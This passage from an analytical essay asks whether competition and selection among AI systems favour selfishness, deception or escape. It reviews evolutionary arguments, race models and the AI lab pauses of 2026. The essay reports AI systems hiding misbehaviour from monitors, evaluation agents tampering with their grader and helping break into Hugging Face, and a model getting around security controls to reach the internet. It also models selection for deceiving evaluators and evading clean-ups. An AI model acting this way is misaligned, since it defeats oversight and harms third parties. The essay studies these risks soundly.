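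Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument, by showing that AI development meets the minimal definition and then drawing conclusions that follow only if selection is blind. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will result, and the traits people have bred into dogs support their point.

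They accept in their reply that domesticated AI could be dangerous. Even the most lethal system an army can develop is domesticated, because people control whether anyone copies it. Dogs such as the American Bully XL are also domesticated, and some have attacked their owners.

### When breeders compete

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in April 2026. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone's control. They doubt that today's AI will stay in the breeder category. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds users' attention, and an attacker for whatever gets past a filter.

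*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, argues that people who select AI systems without coordinating are still acting as breeders. Thousands of people with no common plan produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs. He thinks that AI systems are less likely to converge on selfishness if their breeders want different things, just as dog breeders with different aims produced both poodles and huskies.

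Having separate lineages of AI systems helps only with traits on which their breeders disagree. If nearly every company prefers an agent that does more work without asking permission, that trait can spread through all the lineages, however much they differ in other ways.

Boudry also argues that if somebody breeds AI systems to be addictive or to attack computers, the harm comes from human intentions such as profit, as it did with cigarettes. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address the version of the claim in which owners choose goals that people would collectively reject, and competition could still reward those owners.

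Breeders can also produce aggression without meaning to. A hen can do well in a crowded cage by attacking the others, so a farmer who breeds only from the best layers may be selecting for violence. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead bred from the cages whose hens did best as a group. Within a few generations, the yearly death rate fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent. A company that keeps whichever AI sales agents earn the most could make the farmer's mistake if some of them earn more by taking customers from the others. It might avoid this by following Muir's method and judging the agents by their combined earnings.

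### Traits that breeders cannot see

Failures in AI systems can be harder to detect than deaths among the hens. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

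In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Boudry and Friederich give the less comforting example of potato breeders, who have often produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

AI systems can also change their behaviour when someone tests them, which a potato cannot do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026), cites two cases. In one, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In the other, about 1,200 agents in an evaluation at OpenAI spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the computers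 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks's argument fails even if AI systems can deceive in this way, because an agent that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already have become selfish for some other reason. They add that a truly Darwinian explanation would require systems to become slightly more selfish each generation without developers ever noticing and selecting against it.

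This is a fair objection to the idea that selection creates scheming agents from nothing, but a habit that misleads evaluators can spread without any agent intending it. Boudry argues that deception does not affect a deployed model's future propagation, so the model gains nothing from it. The GPT-4o update is at least a partial counterexample, because users' approval of its answers had become part of its training. *Moloch's Bargain* reports dishonest sales pitches that arose in a similar way. These cases support the claim that selection can spread flattery and falsehood, but they don't show that it produces a desire to survive.

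Müller and his co-authors also think the comparison with domestic animals is misleading. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of their work from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders have selected for traits that don't affect people's ability to control the animals. But AI developers select for intelligence, which may make their systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

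Boudry replies that people have been making chess programs more capable for decades without making them harder to control. But chess programs only choose moves. They have no access to email, money or the tests that decide whether their developers keep them, so they are weak evidence about systems with that access. Boudry argues more convincingly that being able to escape is different from having a reason to.

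### Models that help build their successors

Domestication also becomes less certain if AI systems do the breeding. AI companies already use their models to develop new ones. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

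The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

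A model can write nearly all of its successor's code while people still decide what to keep. How often staff reject a version that the models recommend, and what happens when they do, would be better evidence of whether people still control selection, as breeders do in domestication, than the share of code that models write.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, is a small example. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the programming problems and so decided what counted as success.

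He and Friederich go further and argue that even an AI system directing its own evolution would not select blindly. That may be true, but the comparison to dog breeding is reassuring mainly because the breeders are people who want dogs they can live with. An AI system could select with great foresight for something people don't want.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a case between these two, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. The amount going to design *n* in the next round is

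yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount that design *m* has now, fₘ is the factor by which people let its share grow, and Qₙₘ is the probability that *m* produces *n* as its successor. The sum covers all existing designs. People control f but not Q, because they can refuse to run what a system designs but can't decide what it will propose.

In the long run, a design's success in this model depends more on its descendants' growth factors than on its own. Suppose design A has a growth factor of 1.2 but all its descendants have 1.0, while design B has 1.0 and all its descendants have 1.1. After three rounds, A's line has grown by a factor of 1.2 and B's by 1.21, and B's lead keeps widening. A developer who tests only the current designs could therefore choose A, whose line grows less in the long run.

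Selection does not guarantee better scores either. Without further assumptions, the growth factor can even fall towards zero. Harris proves that it converges to the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself.

Selection based on human ratings can reward deception if evaluators can be fooled. Suppose a system's rating is the sum of its real usefulness and whatever it gains by misleading evaluators. An honest system that scores 10 for usefulness then loses to a deceptive one that scores 9 for usefulness and 2 for deception, and a later design that scores 10 and 2 would beat both. Harris concludes that selection would favour capability and deception together, and suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. That might remove one opportunity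 for deception, but the agents at OpenAI attacked an automated grader, so developers would have to protect the task as well. A narrow task may also leave out much of what people want from AI.

### Cowen's request for a model

Cowen wanted a formal model to include both people's preference for AI systems that please them and contracts between people and AI, since employers already use pay to influence workers whose interests differ from theirs. Such contracts are hard to apply to today's systems, which have no obvious use for pay. Harris's model lets people reward helpful systems with more computing power, but the systems can't respond to what people do by changing how they design their successors.

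Lo and Zhao come closer to what he asked for. In their model, an aligned copy of an AI system uses some of its resources to help people, which leaves less for spreading, while a self-directed copy uses everything to spread. A healthier human population benefits every AI lineage, including those that did nothing for it. So AI's dependence on people is not enough to make selection favour helping them.

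Selection can still favour aligned systems because copies of the same system tend to fail together, for example when they share a data centre. If people restore the helpful copies first, a lineage that helps people is more likely to survive such a failure.

Suppose that a self-directed copy multiplies by 1.3 in a normal round and an aligned one by 1.1. One round in ten is a shared failure, after which people restore 80 per cent of the aligned copies and 5 per cent of the self-directed ones. Over nine normal rounds and one failure, an entirely self-directed lineage shrinks to 0.53 times its original size (1.3⁹ × 0.05), while an entirely aligned one grows to 1.9 times. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned in any round, the lineage grows to 2.2 times its original size. In this example, selection therefore favours partial alignment over complete alignment.

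The aligned copies lose their advantage if people can't tell which copies helped them. If people restore 40 per cent of both kinds, the self-directed lineage grows to 4.2 times its original size while the aligned one shrinks slightly. The aligned copies also lose their advantage if self-directed copies learn to restore themselves. This fits Hendrycks's view that reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer, but it also shows that selfishness does not have to win while they still do.

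Lo and Zhao find several other ways for the arrangement to fail:

- Checking which systems behave well takes effort, and everyone benefits from it, so people are tempted to leave the checking to others. This is a multipolar trap among the humans.
- Selection may favour some help for people but less than they need to survive.
- If people establish alignment by restricting which systems anyone may deploy, it can fade once they lift the restrictions.

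Heavier penalties for bad behaviour don't always help. Suppose a self-directed system scores 10 points a round, a compliant one scores 7, and one that spends resources on evading inspection scores 5. Inspectors catch the openly self-directed system 80 per cent of the time, but they also wrongly accuse the compliant one 10 per cent of the time. Self-direction has the highest expected score when the penalty is 2 points, and compliance does when it is 10. At 30, the compliant system's expected score falls to 4, so evasion becomes the best strategy. More accurate inspection would widen the range of penalties that make compliance the best strategy.

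These models are a partial answer to Cowen, because they show that human choices can reverse Hendrycks's conclusion and under what conditions. They can't show which conditions will hold, since nobody has measured how accurately people reward helpful AI or how soon AI could manage without human support.

### Systems that copy themselves

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human control. Boudry and Friederich accept that if such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, they could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry expects feral AI to appear at some point, through an accident or a malicious release.

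This kind of evolution occurred in Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared that used other programs' code to reproduce, although nobody had designed them. Tierra's programs could not leave the simulation, but Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which language models have copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broken into other computers to do so. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

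They also warn that attempts to remove such systems would select for the ones that are best at escaping. Suppose a million copies are running, and 1,000 of them are disguised. Each round of a clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the disguised ones. After one round, about 10,500 copies remain, and 5 per cent of them are disguised. After two rounds, only about 350 remain, but 71 per cent are disguised. If the number of survivors then doubles every week, there will be a million copies again in about twelve weeks, most of them disguised.

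Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, like the one against computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades but not eliminated. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. One of his readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are friendlier to people than wolves are, because their ancestors were pets. A runaway AI system might likewise keep some of its training, at least at first. However, the HUN-REN account notes that an organism can do harm without being intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. It also predicts that self-copying systems will divert resources that people need to survive.

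Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and his co-authors want complete central human control over all AI reproduction, because imperfect control selects for systems that escape it. Such control would be very hard to establish over models that anyone can download and modify. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until they can measure it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing what the model itself can do.

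## Whether concern for people is a competitive handicap

Competition eliminates a value only if holding it puts the holder at a disadvantage. In the theorems about competing traders, for example, a trader's final goals affect its survival only if they affect how it saves or forecasts. Whether competition would eliminate concern for people therefore depends on how much that concern disadvantages those who have it.

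Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two futures in which the handicap is ruinous. Both involve uploads, which are minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers. In one future, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to handle language, and eventually to manage their lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose ground to those that outsource. The result could be a rich economy of very capable structures in which nobody is conscious. In the other future, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because rivals would keep producing during any hour a worker spent on music or friendship.

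Bostrom thinks the conditions that let people evolve under competition and still tell jokes may be temporary, so their successors might not do the same. Few men try to have as many descendants as possible by donating to every sperm bank that would accept them, and children take years to grow up. Uploaded minds could copy themselves in moments, so their numbers could grow faster than the economy until most of them earned barely enough to keep running. Some apparently useless behaviour also survives because, like a peacock's tail, it is a signal that is hard to fake. Such signals might matter less if a future employer could have an auditor inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches.

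Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition will keep producing things people value; he does not predict either future. He adds that agents who keep their hobbies could die out or merely hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He counts even the shrinking share as a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported good lives, though someone who cares mainly about people alive today might find it tolerable.

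A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind it wants to preserve. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so selection would return as competition between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself.

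### Copying a rival's strategy

Bostrom's stories assume that the agents worth preserving are always less efficient. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, assumes the opposite, that people can use AI to gain influence as effectively as any rival with other goals. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, and both would win, which is impossible.

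Suppose an AI system with alien goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI system, and every group copies what the system does, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the system has. People would keep about 99 per cent of the total. They could decide later how to use it, which helps because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

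Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, made a similar argument about space in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that set out at the same time to settle empty galaxies. The Eudaimonians want to fill them with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can spread just as ruthlessly and start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to settle. Their probes would have to carry a few extra instructions, which Shulman guesses might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

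The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race between probes ends before a tiny lag matters. If reachable resources were endless, even a tiny lag would be decisive, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the lag would not matter, provided that the patient side had the foresight and self-control to compete as aggressively as everyone else until the race ended. Shulman thought that self-control would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

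Firms and states can't postpone their spending so easily. Economic competition has no end point, unlike a race to claim galaxies, which stops when none are left. People who are alive now would starve if their government put off feeding them until it had beaten its rivals. Shulman's argument therefore works much better for concern about future people than for concern about present ones.

### Where the copying fails

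Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail and considers the difficulty of aligning AI the most important. If every powerful system anyone can build would aim to make paperclips, only someone who wants paperclips gains by building one. A firm that doesn't care what goals its systems have can skip alignment work that a careful firm has to do.

Other exceptions apply more to states. A government at war has to protect its people from, say, an engineered virus, which could not infect machines. An enemy can also win concessions by threatening those people, which would not work on a government indifferent to them. Values can drift between generations too. A sixteenth-century nobleman with firm views about the future, for example, had no reliable way to make later generations share them.

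A firm or state that minds disaster less can take risks that a more careful one refuses. Limited liability strengthens this effect in companies, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does.

Many people also care mostly about the near future. Christiano thinks this would give AI systems with other goals a one-time advantage without changing the later competition. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the future might have held. He also doubted that an AI system could follow its owner's wishes closely and still compete, since people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to ask for it. Christiano answered that the owner could give a broad instruction, such as to make money and leave the owner in control of the money. Shareholders already give managers instructions like this. Such an instruction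 works as long as the system serves its owner faithfully, so this exception partly depends on the difficulty of alignment.

### Rivals that want the race itself

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that people will eventually be uncompetitive at nearly all work, but treats whether their values can compete as a separate question. Parents who care about their children's safety don't have to be good at fighting, because they can hire a security guard to protect the children. AI systems could likewise do all the work on people's behalf.

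Carlsmith thinks that *Meditations on Moloch* conflates two problems. One is the multipolar trap, such as an arms race, which an agreement could end. The other is a rival that values the race itself, and an agreement is no help against it. He calls agents that want growth and consumption for their own sake "locusts". Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to make paperclips would gladly agree with its rivals not to burn galaxies, since it needs the material. A locust would refuse because it wants to burn them.

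Competitors other than locusts can also have an advantage over good agents. They might be willing to lie, might not care whether their successors share their values, or might never consider whether their strategy causes suffering. Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful, but it frightens him because the necessary control could turn into tyranny or leave the world stagnant. He still concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of such control, at least against locust-like agents.

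One reader replied that locusts might not capture much, and put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 per cent. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, so whoever reached a resource first could hold it by using a small part of it for defence. The reader estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about a fifth of the future's value, but noted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, which would make defence take more resources. This is all guesswork, but the question of whether defenders have the advantage also arises on Earth, where property law lets a slow-growing firm keep what it has without fighting for it.

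Another reader pointed out that "values" can mean goals, or the habits by which an animal or a traditional culture survives. Strategy-stealing works well for goals, because an agent can change its methods and keep its goals, but it works badly when the value is a rule about methods. A firm that wants to cure malaria can copy nearly anything a tobacco company does to make money, but a firm that values telling its customers the truth can't copy a rival's lies.

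Carlsmith admitted that choosing a rival whose values suit the contest perfectly is a slightly unfair way to refute the assumption. Real competition might never produce such a rival, but it could produce agents that partly resemble one if those that come to value growth for its own sake tend to grow faster.

### One-off and recurring costs

An "alignment tax" is whatever a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, notes that a shorter version of Carlsmith's talk distinguished two parts of this tax. One part comes from development and deployment, which may be slower or more expensive, and the other comes from the system's values themselves, such as a rule against lying. How often a company incurs the tax also matters for competition.

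Suppose two companies each start with half of a market's capital, and capital grows by 10 per cent a round. If one of them spends a tenth of its capital on safety at the start, its share drops to 47.4 per cent. Both then grow at the same rate, so its share stays there. Now suppose it instead gives up one percentage point of growth in every round.

| Rounds | Share after a single cost of 10% of capital | Share after losing 1 point of growth per round |
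|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 49.8% |
| 12 | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 38.8% |
| 200 | 47.4% | 13.9% |

The recurring cost has a smaller effect than the single cost at first, but a larger one from the twelfth round onwards, because each round's loss leaves less capital to grow in the next. The recurring cost multiplies the company's capital relative to its rival's by 1.09/1.10 every round, so the ratio falls towards zero, whereas the single cost multiplies it by 0.9 only once.

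A recurring cost does not slow a company's growth if the money would not have been reinvested anyway. If the rival's owners take out 1 per cent of its capital as dividends every round, and the careful company's owners spend the same share on safety instead, the two companies keep pace. This is one reason saving matters so much in the market selection theorems.

It can be hard to tell whether a precaution puts a company behind by a fixed amount or by a growing one. Suppose a company tests each new model for a month before release. If its engineers begin the next model during the test, the company stays one month behind its rival however many models it releases. If they have to wait for the results, it falls another month behind with each model.

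### When concern for others is an advantage

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI, argued in a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that competition produced kindness, because people who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone. Anger at cheats leads people to punish them, which makes cooperation safer. He thinks that rules such as "thou shalt not steal" summarise what usually benefits people when others can retaliate.

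Millidge also doubts that fierce competition would leave only one kind of agent. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean, but no single species has taken over. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks.

The argument for kindness requires, among other things, that agents meet repeatedly and remember each other. Suppose an honest deal earns each side $3, and cheating earns $5 but ends the relationship. If the chance of another deal after each one is *p*, honesty earns 3 / (1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is more than $5 only when *p* is above 0.4.

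Cooperation also needs agents of roughly equal power, gains to share, and some means of communication. Millidge adds the less obvious condition that agents can't calculate everything. People follow a rule against stealing partly because working out exactly when theft would benefit them is too hard. An AI system that could work it out might cooperate nearly all the time without having anything a moral philosopher would call a value. AI systems might also read each other's internal states, which could make cheating impossible and the values that guard against it unnecessary.

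The condition about power is the most troubling for people because, as Hendrycks warned, they may end up with little to offer in return. Competition could then make AI systems fair and even generous to each other but not to people. Human history supports Millidge's account of cooperation between rough equals better than it supports the hope that the very strong will be kind to the very weak.

### Writers who accept the result

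Hanson doubts that a future with different values would be a tragedy. He argues that our distant ancestors would dislike many of our values, and that we would probably dislike those of our distant descendants even if nobody built AI. He regards AI systems as descendants too, since people make them and they learn from human culture. On this view, trying to fix AI systems' values in advance is an attempt by one generation to control all later ones.

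Hanson is also more optimistic about hard work than Bostrom is. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a society of uploads that work most of their waking hours for near-subsistence wages. He expects most of them to find their lives worth living, because employers would copy the people who were best at their jobs, many of whom enjoy working. In recent years he has worried more about weak competition than strong competition. He argues that modern cultures drift into habits that don't sustain them, such as having very few children, because rival cultures no longer displace those that fail.

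Hanson's argument from history is weaker when applied to Bostrom's unconscious economy. He is right that values change, and few people today wish their great-great-grandparents had been able to prevent it. But each later generation was conscious and had needs much like its ancestors', whereas Bostrom's economy would have nobody to hold the new values.

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and identifies AI with capitalism. In essays from the 1990s, he described capital as an intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources and has no purpose beyond its own growth. In his account, markets have become an end in themselves, although people think they use them to get what they want. Later he argued that a system using its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat one that uses it for anything else. He does not regard this outcome as a malfunction and sees no reason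 why human purposes should limit the process.

Shulman's argument is a good reply to Land's prediction. A system that wants to cure diseases also has reason to become more intelligent first, and loses nothing by having a use for that intelligence later. Land would be right only if wanting something other than intelligence slowed the system down. Even if he were right, that would not be a reason to welcome the result. Bostrom points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but its victory would not be good.

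In a reply to *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a reader who is "more sympathetic to locusts" doubts that all value would vanish unless people froze human values forever. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is much less hopeful about kindness to the weak.

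### What safety costs today

The known drawbacks of making current models safer are mostly modest, though researchers have measured them for only some kinds of safety. In 2022 OpenAI used people's judgements of a model's answers to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. The main training steps took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Scores on some tests of reading and translation fell at first, but mixing in some of the original training data recovered most of the loss. Evaluators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

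That training made the product better for its users, so companies had every reason to adopt it. Safeguards against misuse, by contrast, can raise costs and make the product less useful for ordinary requests. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that block attempts to get dangerous information from its models, such as help with chemical weapons. In its automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of such attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the cost of running the model by about 24 per cent and led it to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. The added running cost recurs with every request, but about a year later Anthropic reported a new version that added only about 1 per cent to the computing cost.

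Human checks, by contrast, may become a greater handicap as AI improves. If an agent takes an hour over a task and a person takes five minutes to check it, the check adds 8 per cent to the time. If a later agent does the task in five minutes, the same check doubles the time. A company that insists on human approval is therefore at a growing disadvantage unless it finds ways to check many tasks at once or lets other AI systems do some of the checking.

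None of these figures measures the cost of giving a very capable system goals that people can rely on. That cost is unknown because nobody has yet shown how to do it.

Buyers may repay some of the expense. A bank has good reason to pay more for an agent that doesn't leak its customers' records. Whether buyers would pay to protect strangers is less clear, but evidence from other products suggests that some do. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American grocery stores, and reported in 2015 that sales of the two most popular bulk coffees rose by almost 10 per cent. Sales of the more expensive labelled coffee held steady when they raised its price by 8 per cent, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 per cent when they raised its price by 9 per cent.

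Someone choosing between two AI agents usually can't tell which one would refuse to help a stranger make a weapon, and may notice only that one refuses more often. Suppose a safeguard adds $10 to a customer's monthly bill and prevents $6 of harm to the customer and $40 of harm to other people. A customer who considers only the $6 will choose an agent without the safeguard. If courts made the supplier pay for the other $40, leaving the safeguard out would cost the supplier more than including it, and companies that included it would have the advantage.

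## Whether rival laboratories and states can hold back

Customers may not pay for precautions that protect strangers, but a company can still afford them if its rivals take them too. The argument's sixth premise is that no competitor can safely leave the race on its own. Several AI companies temporarily slowed down in 2026, so we now have some evidence about this premise as well as theory.

### A model of the race

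*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

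A large µ means teams differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *se*ε/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

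s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least *en*, they choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both have a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent. The better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by about 0.009, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by about 0.005, so both teams have reason to cut. They stop at 0.5, where the two effects are equal at 0.005 and half of all such races end in disaster.

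*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for what each team can expect from the race:

expected payoff = expected safety × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]

In the example, each team gets 0.25, although both would have had 0.5 if they had kept to complete safety. They are in a multipolar trap. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share exceptionally large profits, would make losing less painful. If sharing cut the enmity in the example to 0.5, both teams would choose complete safety.

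### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. As long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − nµ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. A team that is far ahead can afford to be careful, while one that is barely ahead can't. The chance of disaster is then

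1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)µⁿ]

without the last term if µ is less than *e*. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

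Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. If µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak enough to gamble.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose only once and can't make agreements, so the result is poor support for secrecy between real companies. In a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and share the same risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to sustain a slower pace. This makes sense, because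 a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is holding back too. In the same model, firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

A reader of *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 paper, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all. OpenAI's InstructGPT supports this, since training it to follow instructions made it more useful. If so, cutting safety below some level would no longer help a team win, and the race to the bottom would stop there, though that level might still be far too low to keep everyone else safe.

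*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as many rounds in which teams either take precautions or skip them and move faster. Suppose skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast, precautions cost little, and the first team to finish takes the prize unless its shortcuts ruin it. If the risk of ruin is below one in three, teams do better when they all skip precautions, because they finish sooner. Above one in three, they do better when they all take them. But if half the teams are careful, the careless half still earn more on average until the risk reaches about 78 per cent, because they finish ahead of every careful team they meet. In this model, the risk falls only on the team that takes it. If it also fell on the public, people would want precautions at lower levels of risk, but careless teams would have no more reason to take them.

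*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes three reasons for a laboratory to hurry: it may prefer benefits now to benefits later, other people would bear part of the harm from a disaster, and a rival might win. An agreement among laboratories mainly removes the third reason. A laboratory with no rivals could still be impatient and impose risks on everyone else.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

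In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI had already made its safeguards partly dependent on those of other companies in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Under the framework, it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

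Anthropic's new condition closely matches the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links a team's caution to its position in the race. OpenAI's clause is less dangerous than it may sound, because two companies that each promised to stay safer than the other could not push each other to weaken their safeguards. However, a third company that had promised nothing could give both a reason to do so.

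These changes are good evidence that companies find it hard to promise to hold back even if rivals do not. They are weaker evidence about what companies do, because a company can change its promise without dropping a safeguard. Anthropic, for example, held back later the same year, after changing its promise so that it no longer had to.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on one kind of training for models it intended to release. When it announced this in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wanted time to strengthen its research environments and monitor them more closely. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta, which was speeding up. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused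 some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the pause covered training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and OpenAI later said that it had hurt the company's competitive position. That month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

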